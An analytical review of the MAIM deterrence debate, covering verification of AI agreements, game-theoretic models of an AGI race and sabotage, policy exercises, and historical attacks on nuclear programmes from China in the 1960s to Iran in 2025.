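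*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines several kinds of evidence, including satellite images, inspections, cameras and suppliers' records. Whistleblower programmes and records of who has held each chip could still work if a developer divided its training among many small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI data centres away from other power-hungry computing, so that electricity readings would be easier to interpret, and away from military bases, where inspectors might learn other secrets.

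Secret sites are harder to monitor than declared ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) judges that a facility with the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would be difficult to hide, but does not rule it out. Such a facility would be somewhat more powerful than one of China's largest data centres, by the estimate given earlier. The paper traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them and suggests that further work would reduce the number unaccounted for to about a million.

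A state might also hide a training run by scattering its chips. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers a secret run of 10²⁶ calculations, divided among groups of 16 chips whose electricity use is masked by that of larger businesses. The run would need about 130 host sites, and the United States has roughly 235,000 that might be suitable. Fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the sites in use during the two years the run is assumed to take. But inspectors might find the first site only near the end of that period, which is too slow for a recursion that lasts a few months.

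*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Whether they would agree to the necessary access is a political question. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that these numbers reflected how much doubt each government would tolerate and how much spying it feared, and did not come from seismologists. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which would have required on-site inspections. Daley expects AI to sharpen the conflict between verification and secrecy, because better analysis helps inspectors catch violations but also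 lets them infer more of the host's secrets from the same data.

### Where critics and defenders agree

Critics and defenders of MAIM disagree about its name, but both see value in monitoring and verification. MIRI wants earlier red lines that outsiders can monitor, such as limits on making advanced chips or on gathering them in data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states may need earlier lines with wider safety margins, and say that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement. Delaney also considers verification crucial, because a state that cannot tell whether its rival is complying will be under pressure to break the rules first. Such an arrangement would resemble an arms control treaty, with sabotage as the penalty for cheating.

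Both countries would also have to understand the arrangement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that a state will hold back only if it believes its rivals find the forbidden work intolerable and would act on that view. They expect any such arrangement to be temporary, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers pass today's frontier without huge data centres that others can watch or attack. Hendrycks and Khoja also want MAIM to last only some years, until states can move to a more verifiable form of deterrence.

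Both countries would also have to want restraint, and verification cannot make them want it. Daley thinks they are most likely to accept monitoring if neither can be sure that a lead would last. A state that expected its lead to be permanent and decisive would have little reason to let a rival monitor it, and Hendrycks and Khoja think the rival is most likely to attack in that situation.

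## What formal models and policy exercises show

Formal models of the AI race differ mainly in their assumptions about how much the winner gains and the loser keeps. Researchers give each country a few options, assign a payoff to every combination of choices, and work out what two self-interested governments would do. The results can show which assumptions lead to racing or sabotage, but not how often real leaders would attack, because nobody has measured the payoffs. In policy exercises, people respond to an invented crisis and organizers record how they argue. These exercises give some idea of how officials might reason, but the stakes are imaginary and there are few sessions.

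### A race without attacks

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Neither knows the other's choice, and exactly one will develop AGI. The winner receives a payoff of A and the loser B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

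A country whose rival goes slowly gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by accelerating and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma: both countries accelerate and end up worse off than if both had gone slowly. If c is larger, two countries that expect each other to go slowly can both do so. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too, however large c is, because it will lose c either way.

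If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3 (all invented numbers), the gain from accelerating alone is 0.2 × 80 = 16, so the countries race if c is 10 and can hold back if c is 30.

A country that expected to be disarmed if it lost would put B very low, while one that expected its nuclear weapons to still guarantee its independence would put B higher. If B were 60, the gain from accelerating would fall to 8, and both countries could hold back even with c at 10. The kind of reassurance that Patell and Guest recommend would also raise B, by persuading a rival that it could live with second place.

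In a second version of the model, the countries choose a pace and keep to it over many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until then both countries earn something from ordinary AI. Restraint is easier when AGI seems distant, because the earnings from ordinary AI then matter more. Suppose again that B is 20 and c is 10, and that a country earns 1 more per round when both hold back than when it accelerates alone. Restraint then lasts only if the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below one in seven. Cooperation is therefore hardest in the model when AGI looks close, which is also when a rival would be most afraid.

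Neither version lets a country damage its rival's project. The risk of war is part of c, and a country that catches its rival cheating can punish it only by accelerating too. MAIM would add sabotage as another punishment. Abraham and colleagues stress that punishment works only if countries can detect cheating.

### A game in which both sides sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, does include sabotage. In its first model, the United States and China play a prisoner's dilemma once. Cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does, so both choose sabotage.

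This is a poor outcome for supporters of MAIM, who want the threat of sabotage to make sabotage unnecessary. The payoffs below are invented but have the same structure, with the American payoff listed first.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States sabotages | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The table leaves out retaliation outside the AI race. If sanctions, reprisals or the risk of war lowered the saboteur's payoff by 2, the United States would get 2 instead of 4 for sabotaging a cooperative China, and −1 instead of 1 for joining in mutual sabotage. Cooperation would then be the better choice in both cases. A reduction of only 0.5 would leave the dilemma intact. The prediction of mutual sabotage is therefore plausible for untraceable hacking but much less so for missile strikes.

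Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" produced by AGI breakthroughs. Each addition makes the competition less stable. This is surprising for repeated play, which game theorists often find helps rivals cooperate. Abraham and colleagues explain that repetition can help if the players value the future highly and do not know which round will be the last. But the prospect of future cooperation restrains a country only if it expects the game to continue, and a weapon that could defeat its rival for good would weaken that expectation.

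Root's last model adds dangers that accumulate and threaten everyone, including misuse, the spread of AGI to other actors, and AI that does not do what its builders intended. These dangers could create conditions for cooperation to limit the technology's spread. A large c has a similar effect in Abraham and colleagues' model. Roussel (2026) also uses a mathematical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

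### The "suicide region"

Tan (2026), by contrast, concludes in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025, that a larger potential shared catastrophe does not slow the race. "Preemption" in the title means deploying AGI before a rival does, not attacking the rival.

In Tan's model, V is the value of AGI, π is the chance that it is safe, D is the damage to each country if it is not, and I is the cost of deployment. S is the share of the value that goes to the country that comes second. The expected payoffs are

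Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The term (1 − π)D appears in the payoffs for both leading and following, because an uncontrolled AI would harm both countries, so it cancels out when a government compares those payoffs. The government prefers to lead once V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), which does not contain D.

For example, let π be 0.5, D be 100, I be 10 and S be zero. A government would rather lead than follow once V is above 20, but deployment has a positive expected value only when V is above 120. Tan calls the range between 20 and 120 the "suicide region". If V is 60, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower expects to lose 50, so both governments want to go first even though they would be better off if neither deployed. If D doubles to 200, the upper limit rises to 220 and the lower limit stays at 20, so the region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

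A government that thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's has a further reason to hurry. If it estimates that AGI has a 0.6 chance of being safe if it builds it first and 0.4 if its rival does, going first is worth an extra (0.6 − 0.4) × D, which is 20 when D is 100 and grows with D.

D cancels out because the model compares leading with following, and a country follows only if its rival deploys. If a government were confident that its rival would wait, it would compare deploying with waiting, and D would matter again. Tan says that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas this model describes a race already under way. The two models agree more than their conclusions suggest, because c also cancels out in Abraham and colleagues' model once a country expects its rival to accelerate.

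### If the loser can still retaliate

Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that refrains from a first strike normally survives and loses nothing by waiting, while a failed first strike exposes it to retaliation. The threshold for striking is (I + (1 − π)D) / π, where π is now the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used. With the same numbers as before, the prize would have to be worth more than 120 to justify a strike. If the chance of disarming the enemy were only 10 per cent, it would have to be worth more than 1,000.

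Tan finds no similar restraint in the AGI race, based on two assumptions. The first is that waiting cannot protect a country from a rival's unsafe AI, so D cancels out. The second, for which Tan cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that the winner will dominate the loser so completely that the loser can neither retaliate nor keep any of the benefits. This sets S near zero and makes coming second look intolerable. In a shorter version of the argument, the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes second place as guaranteed defeat and the loss of sovereignty.

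If Fearon is right that the loser's surviving nuclear weapons would keep it independent, the second assumption fails. Raising S can roughly represent this, although Tan defines S as a share of AGI's economic value, which is a different kind of benefit from independence. With S at 0.25, the lower limit in the example rises from 20 to 40, and with S above about 0.45, the suicide region disappears. Tan proposes sharing the benefits of AGI for this reason.

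Nuclear weapons could also deter the winner from exploiting its victory. If the leader expected to lose 40 on average from retaliation, and the follower would not share that loss, the lower limit would rise from 20 to 100. But few governments would start a nuclear war because a rival had switched on an AI. The threat would be more believable against a winner that tried to conquer the loser. Even then, nuclear retaliation would not protect against an AI that nobody controlled, so that part of Tan's argument would still hold.

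The countries in Tan's model can only deploy or wait, but if they could attack, attacking would often be the better choice under the same assumptions. The follower in the example expects to lose 50 once the leader deploys, so a strike that was certain to stop the leader would be worthwhile if the follower expected to lose less than 50 by attacking. Its losses could be very high, however, because the leader already has nuclear weapons.

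Tan also expects verification to slow the race during development but add instability near the end, when one country might break out and deploy. Sharing the benefits would reduce that temptation.

### The Two Moonshots exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots. Participants advise the US president, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. They first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has approved a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has reached what it considers to be AGI and asks the government for support.

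The exercise is part of a larger series. Girven, writing for the RAND centre that runs it, counts 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios, with players from government, research, technology and industry. The sessions total more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 or 14 people per session.

Participants in Two Moonshots often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving AI companies access to secret government data. They also wanted the government to be able to judge technical claims for itself, since both the Chinese timetable and the American company's announcement might be wrong.

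Participants disagreed about China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about AI endangering humanity wanted to hinder Chinese progress or speed up American work. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive measures, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Their views on that advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

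RAND's summary does not mention fear of a disarming strike or any decision to sabotage or bomb the Chinese programme. It also does not give the number of participants who favoured sabotage or bombing, and "actions to counter China's AI progress" could mean anything from export controls to cyberattacks. The exercise supports the view that beliefs about a lasting advantage make people more willing to take risks, but it does not show how often those beliefs would lead to an attack.

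Six runs would be too few to estimate such a rate anyway. If a third of groups would choose to attack, there would still be about a 9 per cent chance that none of the six did. The participants were also all on the American side, so the exercise did not test how Chinese leaders would respond to the American company's announcement. Girven says the aim of the series is preparedness rather than prediction.

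### Other games and public opinion

In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, teams represent countries and technology companies. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew lessons from the experiences of people who had run the game. Players often use cyber operations, especially for espionage. Several teams often reach radically transformative AI at about the same time, whereas Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country will develop AGI. Players would have less reason to fear a monopoly if several teams succeeded at about the same time, but they might still attack if they did not expect that outcome.

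TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game played in Paris by 12 people, including former government officials and AI researchers. An hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The game shows that these players would restrict a rival's access to chips, but the greater risk of war was the moderator's judgement.

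In at least one informal game about the AI race, players used conventionally armed missiles to destroy data centres, removing much of the world's computing power. This shows that players can consider such an attack, although they do not have to live with the consequences.

Public opinion might restrain a government or push it towards an attack, but the closest survey evidence is about support for military uses of AI rather than for such an attack. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, on six military uses that varied in how lethal the AI was and how much control humans kept. People who considered AI beneficial were much more supportive. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, so were people who saw greater risks in AI. Fear of the technology evidently does not always make people want their own armed forces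 to avoid it. But people who would accept an AI-guided weapon might still oppose bombing another country's data centres.

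## The record of attacks on rival nuclear programmes

Governments have faced real decisions about whether to bomb or sabotage a rival's nuclear programme before it produced a weapon. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states that did not yet have the bomb. These attacks are the closest historical parallel to an attack on an AI project, because many of the attackers hoped to stop a technology that would change the balance of power.

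### Which programmes other states attack

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers the known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Serious consideration included cases where a leader authorised an attack that never took place, or a government asked another to help with one.

States were more likely to attack a rival's nuclear programme, or seriously consider it, if the two had fought each other before, if the rival was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policy interests diverged. The prospect of military retaliation did not deter attackers, and fear of international condemnation did not seem to either.

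Fuhrmann and Kreps's estimate for past fighting is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. Fox and colleagues got the same result in 2020 by rerunning the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but not the interpretation. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8. Past fighting therefore almost certainly matters, but its effect could be modest or very large, and attacks are too rare to allow a much more precise estimate.

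The study covers only targets without nuclear weapons, so its finding that retaliation failed to deter attacks applies to conventional retaliation and does not show that nuclear weapons would fail to protect an AI project. Leaders have also held back from particular attacks because they feared the consequences. Fuhrmann notes that American officials thought the military consequences of bombing Chinese and North Korean facilities would be too severe. India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, but India dropped it at the last minute, partly for fear of condemnation. Such fears can decide individual cases without producing a general pattern in the statistics.

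The data also miss deliberations that remain secret, and they probably include more American plans than Soviet or Chinese ones because American archives are more open. Most of the attacks took place during wars, when the attacker had already accepted the losses that fighting brings. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps found only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria. They thought an attack on Iran less likely than the press suggested, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought a war directly. Israel did attack in 2025, but the two countries had exchanged missile and air strikes the year before, so the attack counts more against their forecast than against their view that past fighting makes a strike more likely.

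Sobek, Foster and Robison argue that a nuclear weapons programme gives a state's opponents time and a reason to settle old grievances by force before the programme is finished, and their comparison of many countries supports this. *Unfair fights* finds that preventive conflict with emerging nuclear powers is more likely when the initial gap in power is large, and that the danger is not especially high as a rising state nears parity. If the same holds for AI, the United States and China are less likely to fight over it than a strong state and a weak one.

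### The United States and China, 1963–64

In the early 1960s the United States had a large nuclear arsenal and China had none, but the United States chose not to attack. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, trace the decision through declassified documents. President Kennedy feared that a Chinese bomb would endanger the American position in Asia. The head of his arms control agency later recalled him wondering aloud whether an anonymous aircraft could destroy China's nuclear facilities, since there were only a couple.

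In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed forces, listed options for stopping China's nuclear programme that ranged from sabotage by agents from Taiwan to a naval blockade, conventional air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon. But General Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, called overt force unrealistic because China might retaliate and the United States would struggle to justify the attack to the world. He thought Soviet cooperation would improve the odds. Kennedy sent an envoy to sound out Nikita Khrushchev that July, but Khrushchev was not interested and said nuclear weapons would make China more restrained.

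American intelligence was also wrong about China's programme. Analysts assumed that the first bomb would use plutonium, and they mistook a plant at Baotou for the reactor that would produce it. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which the Americans believed was unfinished. Officials considered a commando raid on Baotou, but it would have left the Lanzhou plant standing. In August 1964 the analysts predicted that China would not test a bomb before the end of the year, but China tested one on 16 October.

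Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, weakened the case for an attack in two studies. In 1963 he argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the real balance of power, because the United States could devastate China and China could not reach the United States. In April 1964 he estimated that an attack would delay the Chinese programme by perhaps four or five years. He thought China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. George Rathjens, an official at the arms control agency, thought Johnson underrated the danger of a Chinese bomb, since losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than a similar loss would hurt China.

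On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' recommendation to let China's first nuclear test go ahead rather than launch an unprovoked attack alone. They kept open the possibility of striking the facilities if fighting with China broke out for some other reason. Johnson was seven weeks from an election and campaigning as the candidate of peace. A last approach to the Soviet ambassador failed.

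Burr and Richelson conclude that attacking China's nuclear programme would have done far more harm than good. China pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, and it did not launch the onslaught on its neighbours that some Americans had feared. Some officials kept overestimating Chinese technology. In 1965 the US Navy expected China to have submarine-launched missiles within a few years, and Navy officials proposed sinking the first submarine on its maiden voyage. China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s.

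The United States held back partly because it feared a wider war and partly because of Robert Johnson's estimate of what China could do with a bomb. A similar study of what a rival could do with advanced AI might also calm officials, although Rathjens's objection shows that they could find the same facts more alarming.

### The Soviet threats of 1969

By 1969 China had a small, crude nuclear arsenal. In March its troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed river island, and more clashes followed. In response, the Soviet Union offered to negotiate and hinted that it might use nuclear weapons, particularly against China's nuclear facilities.

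Declassified American documents edited by Burr (2001) show that on 18 August 1969 a Soviet intelligence officer working as a diplomat asked a State Department official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear facilities. The department considered the question a curiosity and put the chance of an attack at less than even. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, disagreed, arguing that the Soviets would not ask such a question lightly.

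The Soviet Union never carried out the attack, and nobody has established why. Soviet records are incomplete, and the threats may have been a bluff. American analysts thought at the time that a strike could not permanently remove the military threat from China and might start a full-scale war. Premier Zhou Enlai had reportedly warned that China would respond with a war that would "know no boundaries".

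Gerson (2010), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, doubts that China's nuclear weapons did much to protect it. Chinese leaders had little confidence in their arsenal and relied mainly on their huge army and the prospect of a long conventional war. The 1969 conflict is therefore weak evidence that a few nuclear weapons are enough to prevent an attack. The United States and China now have much larger and better-protected nuclear forces than China had in 1969, so each should be harder to threaten.

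China dismissed the Soviet threats until the director of the CIA told reporters on 27 August that Moscow had been asking other governments how they would react to a strike. A few weeks later China agreed to negotiate, which Gerson considers a rare case of a nuclear threat forcing a state to do something. But Chinese leaders then came to fear that the talks were cover for a surprise attack. By mid-October they had fled Beijing, and on 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert, the only time it is known to have done so.

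The episode partly supports both sides of the argument over MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of attack to get rivals to negotiate, and in 1969 it did. But the threat also frightened a nuclear-armed government, probably much more than Moscow had intended.

### Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in an air raid in June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several nuclear bombs and destroyed Israel. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and it was under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites. Iranian jets had already bombed the reactor in September 1980, early in the Iran–Iraq War, but had done little damage.

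Fuhrmann points out that Iraq depended on one main facility, Osirak, and was not about to build a bomb, so a single raid could delay the programme. The attack also helped Israel indirectly, because France refused to help the Iraqi programme afterwards. But Iraq then turned to a secret effort to enrich uranium. When the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear facilities in the 1991 Gulf War, some escaped damage because American planners did not know they existed or where they were. Historians still disagree about how much time Israel gained, because nobody knows how quickly Osirak would have led to a weapon or whether Saddam would have started the secret programme without the raid.

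In September 2007 Israel bombed an unfinished reactor at al-Kibar that Syria was building with North Korean help. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy for the US Air Force, but he refused because he expected a severe political reaction to bombing a sovereign country without warning or a public justification.

Syria bulldozed the remains of the reactor, apparently to hide them from inspectors, and few leaders condemned Israel. Israel did not publicly admit the raid until 2018, which made it easier for Syria to avoid retaliating. There is no public evidence that Syria rebuilt the reactor, so the raid may have ended the programme permanently, although the civil war that began in 2011 would have disrupted any programme.

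Both raids succeeded partly because Israel struck early, when each programme still depended on a single site. But an early attack is harder to justify, because the danger is distant and the evidence for it incomplete. A government that wanted to stop an AI project would face the same problem, because the best time to attack might be before anybody could show that the project was dangerous.

### Iran from Stuxnet to the 2025 strikes

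Stuxnet, the malware that Hendrycks and colleagues use as their model for covert sabotage, changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while showing the operators normal readings. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The motive was to slow enrichment without a war. Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed, but its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Estimates of the delay range from a few months to about two years. Iran did not respond with military force.

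Fifteen years later the same two countries bombed Iran. Israel began a 12-day campaign on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. Israel said that Iran was close to being able to build nuclear weapons. Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from the roughly 90 per cent normally used in a weapon. But American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building one. Israel also had an unusually good opportunity, since it had damaged Iran's air defences the previous year and severely weakened Hezbollah, an armed Lebanese group allied with Iran. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and attacked an American air base in Qatar.

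The bombing destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except possibly a new one at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). A leaked preliminary assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the bombing had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, while the Pentagon said in July 2025 that the delay was probably closer to two years.

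Nobody outside Iran can check these figures, because inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. Iran had declared the plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters reported that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Its head, Rafael Grossi, had said in March that the agency believed a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan. The attacks destroyed much of Iran's equipment but left the attackers unsure where its most highly enriched uranium was.

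Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a law of July 2025, citing security concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the strikes, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). During the war that followed in 2026, Iran itself struck data centres. That November, Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats, the Associated Press reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

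In their 2012 article, Fuhrmann and Kreps warned that Iran's programme was spread over many sites, that some might be secret, and that Iran had enough skilled people to rebuild without much foreign help. The uncertainty about Isfahan supports their concern about secret sites and casts doubt on the hope that the threat of attack would lead to inspections of AI projects. A threat might do so before anyone carries it out, but in Iran the attack ended inspections of the bombed sites and gave the government a reason to refuse new inspections.

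### Targets that already had nuclear weapons

No state is publicly known to have carried out a preventive attack on the nuclear programme of a rival that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann finds a few governments or officials who wanted to. Some Americans called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union considered one on China in 1969. After the Osirak raid, Libya hoped to bomb Dimona, the centre of Israel's nuclear programme, but neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union wanted to help.

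Iraq came closest in 1991, when it fired Scud missiles at Israel's nuclear site at Dimona. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but most experts believe it had them long before then. The missiles landed far from the target, and a few of them could not have disarmed Israel, so this was not a serious attempt to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Saddam also had less to lose than a government at peace, because a US-led coalition was already bombing Iraq heavily. The attack still shows that a nuclear arsenal does not always deter conventional missile attacks on a nuclear site.

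No state has launched a preventive attack on a nuclear-armed rival, which is encouraging, but there have been too few opportunities to show how such rivals would usually behave. States also have less reason to attack once a rival has the bomb, because they can no longer prevent it from getting one. Some of the restraint may therefore reflect this weaker motive rather than fear of retaliation.

A state that attacked a rival's AGI project for fear of being disarmed would be trying to save its own nuclear deterrent, whereas Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria to stop those countries from acquiring one. American missile defence is a closer parallel because it could have weakened the Soviet deterrent, and the Soviet Union did not attack in response.

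### How far the comparison with AI holds

The civilian use of a data centre would not necessarily protect it. Osirak was officially a civilian reactor, and Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's Bushehr plant in the 1980s, while it was being built to generate electricity. Fuhrmann also cites a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that specifically prohibits attacks on nuclear plants, but Bushehr and Osirak were both attacked later. But destroying a large data centre would disrupt far more people's work than destroying an unfinished reactor. Bush worried about the political consequences of bombing even a secret reactor in Syria, and those of bombing a commercial data centre would probably be worse.

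AI projects are easier to find than secret nuclear plants but harder to interpret. Large data centres are visible in satellite images, and their owners often advertise them. But nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and measure how enriched it is, while nobody can measure how close an AI is to threatening a nuclear arsenal. American analysts misjudged China's first bomb even though they understood the physics and knew the two main ways to make one, and analysts of a foreign AI project would have less information to work with.

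An attacker also has a clearer deadline with a reactor, because bombing it after it has started up may spread radioactive material. Israel struck Osirak and al-Kibar before they were operating. An AI project has no equivalent point when an attack suddenly becomes more dangerous to bystanders, so a government could keep postponing the decision or attack at almost any time.

The statistical pattern suggests that an American attack on China is more likely than the reverse. The two countries fought each other in Korea, their interests diverge, and China is highly autocratic. The United States is a democracy, and Fuhrmann found that every strike on a state without nuclear weapons had a non-democratic target. This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that a state defending a monopoly on AGI is more likely to attack, but it fits poorly with forecasts in which China attacks the American leader. The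 pattern may not apply here, though, because it comes from cases in which the attacker feared an irresponsible government with a bomb. American democracy would not reassure Chinese leaders who feared a disarming strike by the United States.

An AI project would probably recover from an attack faster than the nuclear programmes of Iraq and Syria, which each relied on foreign suppliers for a single reactor. A developer could keep copies of its models in several places and resume work on other chips, although replacing thousands of destroyed chips could take a long time. Iran is a better comparison because it had many facilities and its own experts. The countries that bombed it in 2025 were at war with it again within a year.

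## Sabotage between nuclear-armed states

Nuclear-armed states have seldom attacked each other openly, but they have skirmished on their borders, armed each other's enemies and broken into each other's computers. Strategists have argued since the 1950s over whether nuclear weapons make such limited hostility more or less likely. Most steps on Hendrycks and colleagues' escalation ladder fall short of war, so the debate also applies to sabotage of AI projects.

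### The stability-instability paradox

In 1954 the British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart wrote that the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely but limited war more likely. The political scientist Glenn Snyder developed the idea in a 1965 essay, and it became known as the stability-instability paradox. When both sides can retaliate after a nuclear attack, neither can gain by starting a nuclear war or convincingly threaten to start one over a minor dispute. An aggressor can therefore begin a limited attack with less fear that it will end in catastrophe. Robert Jervis, another political scientist, wrote in 1984 that a military balance stable at the level of all-out nuclear war becomes less stable at lower levels of violence.

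In *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia*, Krepon describes how the Eisenhower administration threatened "massive retaliation" partly to discourage small local attacks. But the Soviet Union could retaliate massively too, so it had reason to doubt that the Americans would carry out the threat over a minor attack. By the same reasoning, a Chinese intelligence service that ruined an American training run would have little reason to fear a nuclear response, because the United States would be risking its own cities over lost computing time.

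Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) point out in *No paradox here?* that Jervis's 1984 book rejects the idea that secure retaliation makes conventional war more likely, since a state that starts a small conflict cannot be sure of keeping it under control. Jervis added in his 1988 article *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* that speed makes this uncertainty worse. Governments in a long conventional war have time to negotiate before the damage becomes unbearable, but a nuclear war could destroy both sides within days or hours. On this view, any clash between nuclear powers carries a risk that nobody can calculate, which restrains both sides.

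Later models explore the same risk. Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* assumes that conventional fighting can lead to an accidental nuclear exchange, so conventional forces matter partly because they affect how long the fighting lasts. Trager's *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (2024) finds that conventional war becomes much less likely when either side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. Both sides of the debate accept that fear of escalation restrains states, but they disagree about how much of that fear remains once both states can retaliate after a nuclear first strike.

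### Statistical tests

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, compared pairs of states and found that when both had nuclear weapons, the odds of war were much lower but they took more risks in less intense disputes, as the stability-instability paradox predicts. When only one had them, disputes and wars were both more likely.

In Bell and Miller's (2015) analysis, *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, two nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight a war than other pairs of states, and were neither more nor less likely to engage in low-level conflict. Earlier work had implied that nuclear pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars. Part of the difference came from a computational error that, as Bell and Miller (2013) explain, had inflated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million.

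Earlier conflicts explained most of the rest of the difference. Governments often build nuclear weapons because they already have dangerous enemies, so a study that ignores earlier conflicts may wrongly attribute later ones to the weapons. India and Pakistan, for example, had fought three wars before either tested a nuclear device. Bell and Miller found little evidence of extra low-level conflict once they accounted for how often two states had fought before both had nuclear weapons.

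Bailo and Goldsmith think both studies compare nuclear rivals with the wrong countries. On their scale of armed conflict, pairs of nuclear states averaged 0.25 between 1954 and 2010, while pairs without nuclear weapons averaged 0.01. This large gap is misleading because most of the non-nuclear pairs are countries like Tanzania and Turkey, which have no reason to fight each other. The nuclear pairs also include allies such as Britain and France.

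They instead built an artificial comparison for each of three rivalries. For India and Pakistan, they combined other pairs of states so that the mixture's record of conflict closely matched the real one before 1990, when they consider Pakistan to have become a nuclear power. The real rivalry then became more violent than the mixture, as the paradox predicts. The rivalries between China and India and between North Korea and the United States did not become more violent than their comparisons. Three cases cannot settle the question, and the North Korean data cover only a few years after the country's first nuclear test. The same two researchers nevertheless call the evidence for the paradox "very flimsy" in E-International Relations' *Ignore the Paradox*.

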